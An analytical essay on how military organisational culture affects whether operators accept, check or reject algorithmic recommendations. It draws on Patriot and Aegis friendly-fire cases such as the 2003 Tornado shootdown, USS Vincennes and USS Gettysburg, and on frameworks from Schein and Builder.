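# How military organisational culture shapes whether soldiers accept, reject or pass up algorithmic recommendations

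## What soldiers do with algorithmic advice, and what organisational culture is

Military organisational culture is the set of shared assumptions, habits and rewards that teach members of an armed force what counts as competent and proper conduct. It affects how they use AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer a person an identification, a ranking or a course of action that the person may accept or refuse. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which helps staffs identify targets and which US Central Command has reportedly used in the war against Iran. Ukraine has Delta, which pools sensor data from the battlefield. Commanders and operators still decide, at least formally, and they respond to the advice differently. Some of that difference comes from orders, some from screen design and some from the individual user. It is hard to establish how much comes from culture,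 partly because researchers still have little evidence on how militaries interact with AI, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment*.

### A hostile label and a few seconds

An air-defence operator watches a display of tracks, each representing an object the radar has detected. One track is labelled "hostile" and is closing on the ship. Sailors may die if the label is right and nobody fires, but firing on a wrongly labelled track may kill friendly forces or civilians. Fortune (2024) reported that fire from Yemen's Houthi rebels has at times left sailors in the Red Sea only seconds to decide.

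On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation of the incident. The cruiser's displays tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for incoming cruise missiles. One missile brought down a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The press accounts do not describe Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, as recommending the shots. The crew had very little time and was working from a wrong picture of the situation, which software and people had assembled together.

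An operator with a hostile label on the screen can respond in six ways:

- Accept after checking: compare the label with other evidence, such as the object's speed, course and transponder reply, and act on it because the evidence agrees.
- Accept unchecked: act on the label alone.
- Reject on evidence: overrule the label because a particular fact contradicts it.
- Reject on intuition: overrule it because it feels wrong, or because the operator distrusts such systems, with no particular fact in hand.
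- Ignore: carry on as if the label were not there, perhaps because the last twenty were false alarms.
- Refer upward: pass the label to a superior for decision.

*The System and the Singularity*, an article from West Point's research centre, the Modern War Institute, considers only two reactions, acceptance and rejection, and warns that soldiers who distrust a system on principle will leave expensive equipment unused. This two-way division is easier to observe, since a ship's log may record that somebody fired but not whether anybody looked at the transponder reply first. However, it leaves out whether soldiers check the advice, which matters most. Another article from the institute, *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*, describes soldiers who take output at face value and then treat the machine as having made the choice. This lets them shift responsibility without involving a superior.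 Referring the decision upward gives it to a person who has authority but less time, and can lower the operator's standing.

Evidence against a recommendation can also fail to reach the person who has to decide. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the Gettysburg case in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the official report came out, relying on unnamed sources. He believed that one operator had correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that the message then got stuck in the computer system. If Eyer is right, someone aboard had the evidence to reject the hostile identification, but it never reached the captain.

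### Right advice and wrong advice

Whether a response to advice was good depends on whether the advice was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran an experiment in which people classified an aircraft as friendly or enemy, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. They sorted the results into four categories.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
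| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. Of the two, the table's four cells include only errors of commission. They leave out, for example, an operator who does not check an approaching aircraft because the software has not flagged it.

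Algorithm aversion means discounting an algorithm's advice even when it is right or better than the alternative. The table's use of this label is too broad, because a person who keeps a first answer against correct advice may distrust algorithms or may simply feel sure of the answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish the two with their design. A single trial in the automation-bias cell does not show bias either, since a careful operator who checks everything available will still sometimes follow wrong advice.

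Percentages from such a table also depend on which trials are counted. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. But the 516 include trials with right advice, in which nobody could make that error. When the researchers limited a statistical model to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rate for cadets was 8.3 per cent.

Calibrated reliance means following advice as often as its reliability in the situation justifies. Following it more or less often than that is a fault.

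### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a system and an operator must each label 100 tracks as either friend or foe. The system labels 90 correctly, and the operator, working alone, labels 75 correctly. Both are right on 67 tracks, only the system on 23, only the operator on 8, and neither on 2. These figures are almost the same as they would be if the two made unrelated errors. The operator and the system disagree on 31 tracks, and the final number of correct identifications depends on how the operator settles those.

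| What the operator does | Decisions that match the advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 90 |
| Rejects all advice and decides alone | 69 | 75 |
| Checks well: catches 6 wrong labels, overrules 2 right ones | 92 | 94 |
| Checks badly: catches 4 wrong labels, overrules 6 right ones | 90 | 88 |
| Overrules 8 labels at random | 92 | about 84 |

The number of correct decisions is 90, plus the wrong labels caught, minus the right labels overruled. Checking therefore helps only if the operator catches more wrong labels than he overrules right ones, and an operator who checks badly would do better to accept everything. So would one who has no time to check, provided that both kinds of error are equally harmful. They may not be, since one can bring down a friendly jet and the other can leave a warship's crew open to attack.

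A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias. The operator who checks well and the one who overrules at random both match the advice 92 times in 100, yet their results differ by about ten decisions. An operator who never looks at the system still matches it 69 times. To show automation bias, a researcher has to look at cases where the advice was wrong and the operator had the time and means to find that out. The bias is harder to study in good systems. It is also more important to study there, because the reliability that justifies accepting advice also wears down the habit of checking it. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

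The average of 90 can also mislead. Suppose the system is right on 76 of 80 tracks when its data are good and on only 14 of 20 when a data link is failing, while the operator is right on 75 per cent of both groups. The best simple policy is to follow the system on the 80 and decide alone on the 20, which gives 91 correct decisions. But this works only if the operator knows that the link is failing. The watchstanders on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder, was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Checking a label against a feed that has failed unnoticed does not verify the label. In the example, the number of tracks that only the operator gets right falls from eight towards zero when operator and system depend on the same bad data.

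### Schein's three levels of culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the best-known model of organisational culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, first published in 1985. He distinguished visible practices, which he called artefacts, from stated values and unspoken assumptions. The Gettysburg case offers a military example of each, though there is some doubt about the example of an unspoken assumption.

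Visible practices are those an outsider can watch, such as who speaks on the radio circuit, who stands behind whom and how a unit trains. An official of the Truman's strike group told investigators that its joint training had consisted of working down a list, with no chance to find out what did not work and try again. An outsider can misread such a practice, because a rushed exercise may reflect indifference to learning or only a shortage of days at sea.

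Stated values are those the organisation professes. The US Navy expects "forceful backup", meaning that a subordinate who sees a superior making a mistake should speak up and keep speaking. The cruiser's crew did not act on this value. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the findings, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of forceful backup on the ship among the causes.

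Unspoken assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they rarely put them into words. Schein held that these assumptions govern conduct when they conflict with stated values. One example would be "If the equipment were broken, somebody would have told us." Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the identification equipment and Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, were working. The published findings don't establish whether people across the ship habitually thought this way or believed it simply because they had received no fault report. Assumptions are always hard to identify in this way. Researchers can use questionnaires to measure stated values, but they have to infer assumptions from what people do under pressure and what their superiors reward.

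### Telling culture from its rivals

Imagine four operators who each accept a hostile label without checking it.

Soldiers who defer to a machine may be obeying a formal rule that tells them to leave it alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 on a catapult launch. The flight manual instructs the pilot to stay "out of the loop" while monitoring closely, because the computer sets the climb angle better than a pilot can by hand. A pilot who complies shows no bias. Kahn and colleagues argue of AI in general that if procedures told soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justified, the fault would lie with the senior officers who approved those procedures.

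Another person trusts machines by temperament rather than because of military training or tradition. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

For a third, the problem is the display, which shows a large red label but puts the evidence behind it two menus down. Interfaces can confuse even well-trained people. Kahn and colleagues' study of automation bias describes how, in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

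The fourth works in a crew that admires speed and sees asking for a second look as a sign of nerves. Culture is the explanation only in this case, but the log entry is the same in all four.

The 2024 study sorts the causes of automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organisation. Its organisational category includes formal guidance, inspections, incentive schemes and informal norms. Culture in Schein's sense is narrower, covering only what would survive if somebody rewrote the manual overnight. This distinction suggests some tests. If crews still accept labels unchecked after the rule requiring it has gone, the rule was not the only cause. If an operator's habits change after a move to another unit with the same software and orders, temperament cannot be the only cause. If a new display changes behaviour at once in every unit, the old display was probably the main cause.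 The most informative comparison is between two units with identical equipment and orders, though even these may differ in workload, hours of training or the quality of one commander. Researchers also cannot assign recruits to services at random, and people who choose the artillery may already differ from those who choose intelligence work when they join.

Single accidents are poor material for such tests because several things fail at once. On the Gettysburg, Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks, and the Navy later found faults in the Aegis software across the fleet and has spent more than $55 million on them since the incident. The cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Crew members skipped procedures, and calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded. Investigators blamed the commanding officer most heavily, but Breaking Defense's *Navy blames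 crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for not voicing concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology. Those last two findings look most like culture, but if the equipment had worked, there might have been no concerns to voice.

### The channels through which culture acts

In *Trust in AI*, a Royal United Services Institute paper, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that trust in military AI depends on command structures, culture and leadership as well as on how well the software performs. They also argue that trust is hardest to achieve at the level of the whole organisation. They base this on the literature and on interviews with experts and users, so it is an informed argument rather than a measurement. Kahn gives a reason to expect strong effects in armed forces, because they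 control their users through doctrine, policy and training to a degree that few civilian employers can.

Doctrine, an armed force's official written guidance, is a formal rule that could in principle compete with culture, but in practice officers write down what their service already believes, and recruits absorb the belief along with the text. The US Army and Navy run similar missile-defence systems, but the Army leans towards relying on the machine with Patriot, while the Navy leans towards relying on the crew with Aegis. Identity has a less formal influence, through the kind of judgement that pilots, gunners and analysts learn to admire in colleagues. Education can give officers a realistic idea of how often software fails, and in what conditions. Rank determines who may contradict whom, and how forcefully. Wartime orders set the pace and the tolerance for error, which can prevent checks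 that everyone agrees are desirable. Crews learn from exercises what their superiors praise, and they also learn from software that is never wrong in training or an umpire who rewards only the fastest shot.

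## Doctrine, default settings and crew roles: Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and the US Navy each operate an air-defence system that can detect, identify and fire at an object without anyone pressing a button. The Army's Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers on land. The Navy's Aegis does similar work aboard cruisers and destroyers. In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered merging the projects that became Patriot and Aegis but decided that a fully common system was impractical (Montgomery, *Trust in the Machine*, 2019). Kahn and colleagues compare the two in their 2024 study of automation bias for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, because the systems are so similar but the services govern them so differently. If soldiers and sailors respond differently to nearly the same automation, the automation cannot be the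 only reason.

### From radar track to launch

Launching a missile at a radar track requires deciding what the object is and whether to shoot at it. Software can take over one or both decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe four settings, which Patriot and Aegis both have under different names.

| Setting | Who identifies the track | Who launches | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
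| Manual identification | Operator | Operator | The track has no identity and no missile leaves |
| Automatic identification | Software | Operator | The track gets a label, but no missile leaves |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Software, which also picks out the threats | Operator | The threat stays on the screen and no missile leaves |
| Automatic engagement | Software | Software | A missile leaves |

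Under manual identification, the operator labels a track friend, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query. Automatic identification applies programmed rules to much the same data. Aegis splits automatic identification into three functions that a crew can switch on separately. One sends an IFF query to everything in a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes from the display any tracks that look like weather or other clutter. In semi-automatic engagement, the software alerts the operator to threatening tracks, and Patriot also ranks them. In automatic engagement, the software fires at whatever meets the set conditions, although a person can still call off the shot.

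The last step in automation, from semi-automatic to automatic mode, reverses the effect of hesitation. An operator who freezes in semi-automatic mode may let a real missile through, while one who freezes in automatic mode may let the system kill a friendly pilot. The service's choice of default mode therefore determines which mistake a slow or distracted operator risks making.

Aegis crews have more say over their system's rules than Patriot crews do. Montgomery, a Navy commander writing at the Naval War College, describes how Aegis operators write "doctrine statements" before a deployment. These are if-then rules based on a track's range, altitude, course, speed and IFF reply, and crews should rewrite them when the ship enters a new region. Patriot's automatic mode is closer to a single switch. Hawley (2017) complains in *Patriot Wars* that it gives operators few chances to influence an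 engagement once it has begun.

### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. By his account, Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived anti-missile system of the early 1970s that the Army built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where software has many more chances to misidentify objects. Hawley took part in early studies that found the software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance instructing units not to use the automatic mode.

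Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Those engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to control step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts still dispute how many they hit, but the Army came home "very full of itself", in Hawley's words, and began to rely on the automatic mode, although there had been anecdotal reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but says he got nowhere with it. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

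By 2002 the Army's manual for Patriot units named automatic engagement as the default. Kahn and colleagues quote its reasoning for ballistic missiles, which is that operators have few decisions left to make and very little time to make them. Training reinforced this default. The Army's board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and Hawley adds that crews qualified for duty by carrying out procedures correctly. A soldier could presumably pass many such drills without seeing the system mislabel an object. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators learned a bias towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Schein's model would class this bias as an unspoken assumption, although the Army had more or less stated it.

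### The Tornado: approving a wrong identification

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the American Patriot crew had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radar emissions, so the crew believed it was heading for them.

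Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the RAF inquiry's findings to Parliament, said the immediate cause was that a battery following its self-defence rules of engagement misidentified the jet, but that no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal (2004) lists Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the key factors. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) uses the phrase "wide classification criteria", which suggests that the inquiry considered the criteria too broad. The jet's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to its crew to be working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through another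 battery.

FlightGlobal also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here probably means that it was working without its normal link to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They do not say which incidents, but the British inquiry described a crew with about a minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests that the Tornado incident was one of them.

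The sequence would then have run as follows. The software compared the track's flight with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were wide enough to fit a jet on its way home. The IFF query brought no friendly reply. The screen showed a hostile missile approaching the battery, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The software had already classified the track as a missile, so the operator had to decide only whether to shoot at it.

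He could have reopened it, but nothing at his console would have helped much, because the label, the approach towards the battery and the silent transponder all supported the same conclusion. He needed outside information to refuse, such as a flight plan or a warning from headquarters, and the battery lacked its normal link. His approval is therefore a less clear case of automation bias than it seems. He followed wrong advice, but a suspicious, well-trained crew with the same screen and the same minute to decide might have fired too. The training made him less likely to check again, though a check would have been less useful without the missing equipment.

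### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Coalition pilots had come to fear Patriot by then, and Montgomery quotes one who was relieved that the battery had one fewer radar to target them with.

The third incident, about a week later, killed a US Navy pilot. Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch but did not want to give up the automatic mode, so they kept the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries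 were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker as it approached, and picked up the Navy pilot's F/A-18.

Brookings cites a different version from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's version, nobody approved that shot. Both may be describing the director's order, but the report's version implies that he failed to check the information, while Hawley's implies that he wanted to wait and did not know, or forgot under pressure, what his order would do in that mode. If Hawley is right, a safeguard that the commanders had improvised contributed more to the second fatal shooting than blind faith in the machine did. An Army board recommended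 reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Montgomery summarises its three main criticisms: the IFF system performed poorly, information from different sources was never combined into a shared picture of the air, and Patriot's procedures and software did not suit the conditions in Iraq. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the board called the IFF problem "not exactly a surprise", since it had already appeared in training, and could not understand why nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

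The board found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software because the Army expected heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A missile label deserves less trust when missiles are few and friendly flights are many, even if the software is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about four false missile labels. A crew that believed every missile label would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time in a war with 400 real missiles, but about 31 per cent of the time in a war with nine. Operators who had learned to trust the labels for the first war would be badly overconfident in the second.

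The board also judged Patriot a "substantial success" overall, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, and Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that Patriot engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas it was protecting. It fired at nine missiles and two friendly jets, so 18 per cent of its engagements were fratricides. Counting the lock-on to the F-16 makes it three incidents in 12, or 25 per cent. Neither figure measures how readily crews accepted bad advice, because neither includes the false tracks they left alone, of which there seem to have been quite a few. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battalion, described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real, so at least some of them had stopped trusting the system without question.

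### Aegis and the captain's key

The Navy deliberately puts a person between identification and launch. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and Kahn and colleagues note that they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Montgomery describes a further barrier, the Fire Inhibit Switch, a physical switch with a key that disables the missile launchers. Aegis can still track targets and make recommendations when the launchers are disabled.

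She gives two reasons for the arrangement, drawn from interviews with combat-systems operators. The first is a norm that the decision to kill belongs to a human, specifically the commanding officer. The second is doubt about the equipment. Operators do not fully understand how their many if-then statements interact, and they know that radar near a coast can show false contacts and miss real ones. Her notes name only one interviewee, a former air-defence instructor, so this is weak evidence about the whole fleet. But it suggests that the Navy's reluctance comes partly from sailors' reasonable doubts about their radar and partly from a belief about command that better radar would not change.

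Kahn and colleagues also rely on a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns officers that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. If a contact gives no IFF reply, the manual recommends getting as many aircraft as possible to take a look at it. But a crew that is short of time and cannot get the correct reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a Navy crew would have reached the same identification of the Tornado as the Army crew did, because the aircraft's transponder was not working and only one minute was available. The manual teaches officers to distrust the equipment but does not necessarily teach restraint, although other rules would still govern whether to fire.

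Human control also carries risks. Montgomery opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea. Its launchers are locked for a peacetime mission, and it sinks because the crew has less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles. She argues that the Navy expects almost superhuman awareness from its captains, and that faster missiles are making this expectation less realistic.

### USS Vincennes

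On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The airliner climbed steadily along a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian IFF code. Sailors in the cruiser's combat information centre attached a military code to it, reported that it was descending, and classified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer radio calls on the distress channels. The Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

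*Machine Failing*, by the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding, recounts that the official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including a rising altitude. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the system had identified a civilian aircraft. A correct altitude and a civilian code fall short of that, because someone still had to conclude from them that the aircraft was civilian. Fogarty emphasised time and fear. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. In the passage that Montgomery quotes, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gun battle took up most of his attention. He also had great confidence in the team that was giving him the wrong information.

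Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, in which sailors who had learned to doubt a system failed to trust it when it was right. But the inquiry's findings contain little evidence that anyone aboard looked at the rising altitude and disbelieved it. The crew seems not to have taken it in. The Navy's investigators and Congress explained this as "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit one. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later offered another explanation, in which Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the number assigned by a nearby frigate. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the computer would have returned the data of this descending aircraft. On this reading, the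 crew trusted Aegis too readily, because nobody checked which aircraft the data belonged to.

Montgomery suggests that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on Aegis. That is possible if relying on it means reading the altitude from the correct track. It is less clear what Aegis would have done in automatic mode, because that depends on the firing conditions the crew had set.

### How much of the difference is culture

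The documents show that the two services wrote different rules for similar machines, but they are weaker evidence that different cultures produced those rules. The Army text is an operations manual from 2002 and the Navy text is a training manual from 1991, so they differ in type as well as date. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident. Its warnings about faulty equipment may be a lesson from the disaster, and they are not evidence of what the cruiser's crew had learned beforehand.

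Patriot and Aegis also do different jobs, and two services with identical attitudes to machines might well have written different rules for them. A ballistic missile gives a crew less time than an aircraft does, so an Army that expected many missiles had a practical reason to prefer automatic fire. Montgomery adds that a Patriot battery defends a fixed area against a narrow range of threats, often under fairly junior soldiers. An Aegis ship has to watch every direction, frequently in peacetime, when a stray missile could start a war. Time pressure does not explain everything, because Aegis ships can also face missiles with only seconds of warning, and the Navy still keeps the key. The speed of a Scud does not explain why the Army drilled its crews by rote either, since soldiers who have only a minute arguably need more practice with misleading tracks beforehand.

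Three shootings are a small sample, and each was studied because people died. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how often crews on either system overruled an identification in routine operations. A crew that spared an airliner because it doubted the system's identification would probably not appear in such a study.

Attitudes also vary too much within each service to support a simple contrast between trusting soldiers and sceptical sailors. The frigate USS Sides, which had an older radar, was about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, and her captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He later said that the intelligence reports predicted the worst every day, and that anyone who read only those and never went up on deck could become paranoid. Investigators of the 2024 friendly-fire incident blamed the crew of the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, partly for relying too much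 on the ship's technology. The Army forbade automatic fire in 1984 but had made it the default by 2002. A new mission and one apparently successful war explain that reversal better than a long-standing trust in machines, which cannot account for both policies. Such events can change a service's assumptions within a decade.

The best evidence that such assumptions mattered comes from Hawley, who watched the change from inside. He wrote his warning 11 years before the shootings, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Still, he is a single witness recalling an argument that he turned out to have won. He also does not separate the effects of complacency, short training, rapid crew turnover and software that could not handle ambiguity,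 and it may be impossible to do so.

### Ding's rival account: software and acquisition

Ding thinks that most accounts of such accidents start too late, because they look at what crews did with a system, when the decisions that mattered were made years earlier, during its design. American weapons software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and testing and deployment come afterwards. Soldiers first use the product near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this causes accidents through confusing displays, hazards that designers never discover because they do not know how soldiers work, and known hazards that are too expensive to fix.

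Ding's evidence on Aegis comes largely from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, in the mid-1970s, who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He remembers screaming at his boss about it and losing the argument. Operators therefore had to compare readings taken at different moments and work out in their heads, in the middle of a fight, whether a plane was climbing or descending. Jaffe says the Navy contributed to the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Congress's auditors also criticised the tests of Aegis, because crews could often work out when a test attack was coming and from where. The auditors' report came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews from before it. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in Fogarty's 153-page report and none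 to RCA.

Ding stresses Patriot faults that people had already found. Testing had revealed that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, as it did with the Tornado. According to Hawley, an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it, and the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it. Ding also cites the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991. A timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had a patch but gave it no priority because they doubted that crews would leave the system on for so long. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have prevented many of the 2003 incidents, given how little time and information they had. This seems right for the Tornado, at least.

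If Ding is right, the contrast between the services matters less than the fact that the designers of both systems had hardly consulted people like the crews who used them. His counter-example is the Air Force's Kessel Run unit, which writes planning software in short cycles with its users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, it repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. Ding admits that this was a single mission and that a mistake in a flight schedule is different from a mistaken missile launch.

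The contractor supplied an automatic mode, but the Army decided when to use it, and it reversed its policy between 1984 and 2002. Upgrades partly explain the reversal, since the early Patriot could not shoot at ballistic missiles, but they do not explain the shorter training. The Army also failed to correct the fault that led to the loss of the Tornado, and left it out of operator training. Correcting it might have taken years and a new contract, whereas telling crews about it would have taken an afternoon. The missing indicator that Jaffe describes may have made the error on the Vincennes more likely, but other Aegis crews read the same display without shooting down airliners, and Ding does not show how often they misread it.

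One could also answer that buying weapons this way is part of military culture, since officers who field a system with known defects and expect the crew to cope have made an assumption about whose problem it is. That is fair, but if culture includes procurement, it explains nearly everything and becomes hard to test. Hawley blames the acquisition process, which he calls a harder problem than the technology, but he also blames the training and the command climate. In a passage that Ding quotes, Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares trace the crews' failings to people ranging from concept developers and software engineers to trainers and unit commanders.

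The Army changed its rules after 2003, which should help decide between these explanations. Trainees now learn to question the system's identifications, and there is more oversight before a launch. According to Brookings, a later manual allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles automatically. But in 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the new rule protects a jet only if the software recognises it as an aircraft. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots, that training was not much longer than before, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when a test departed from its script.

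## Service, branch and occupation: whose judgement each group trusts

Doctrine sets out when a soldier should use a system, but whether he thinks the system is any good may depend on his trade. A gunner, a pilot and an intelligence analyst can work under the same manual, but each has spent years learning a different kind of judgement that software can now attempt.

### Pride in a skill

Professional identity is a person's sense of what makes somebody good at the work. People pick it up from the feats their colleagues talk about and from seeing who gets promoted. The US Air Force has always chosen its chief of staff from its pilots, so a young officer can see which kind of judgement leads to the top job.

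How service members respond to algorithmic advice depends on which of their skills the machine seems to replace. A fighter pilot may be glad of a program that fills in his maintenance forms and resent one that picks his targets, even if the second is more accurate. Resentment makes him more likely to reject good advice. When people regard a task as a chore, they may instead accept bad advice because they don't bother to check the software. If identity matters, the same person should treat advice differently from task to task, a pattern that a general liking for machines would not produce.

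Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, draws on the political scientist Stephen Rosen to argue that armed forces tend to be conservative about technology that threatens their existing cultures and missions, so senior officers may start out inclined to distrust AI.

US Special Operations Command seems to divide tasks in this way, at least in public. Its head, Admiral Frank Bradley, told a conference in Tampa that troops must be "very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He could imagine AI determining what to hit, but only once people were confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended. The command's top enlisted official talked about giving AI administrative work, and its acquisition chief about using it for "mundane tasks". The head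 of Air Force Special Operations Command told Congress in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" in the Iran war to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds. A mistake in this seemingly clerical work could reveal a source.

Bradley did not attribute his caution to his operators' pride in their skill. His units carry out the US military's most dangerous missions, which is reason enough to worry about errors. He also said little about what his troops do when a recommendation appears on a screen.

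### Builder's service personalities

*The Masks of War* (1989), by the RAND analyst Carl Builder, is the best-known account of how the American services differ. Builder thought each service had a lasting personality, which showed in what it revered and how it measured itself. The Navy revered tradition, above all the independence of a captain at sea, and measured itself by how many ships it had. The Air Force revered technology and cared most about how advanced its aircraft were. The Army saw itself as the nation's loyal servant, measured itself in people, and took more pride in soldiering skills than in equipment.

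Builder wrote decades before today's decision-support systems, and he was explaining how the services argue about strategy and budgets. The predictions below therefore extrapolate from his descriptions of them. They assume that all three services receive the same advice from the same software, with the same accuracy.

| Service | What its personality would predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
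| Navy | Sailors accept advice that goes to the captain and resist advice that bypasses him | Acceptance stays the same whoever has the final say |
| Air Force | Airmen accept technical advice most readily, except where it replaces a pilot's judgement | Pilots accept advice about flying and targets as readily as advice about maintenance |
| Army | Soldiers follow the system when their orders and manuals tell them to, and their habits change when the manual does | A new manual changes behaviour no more than it does in the other services |

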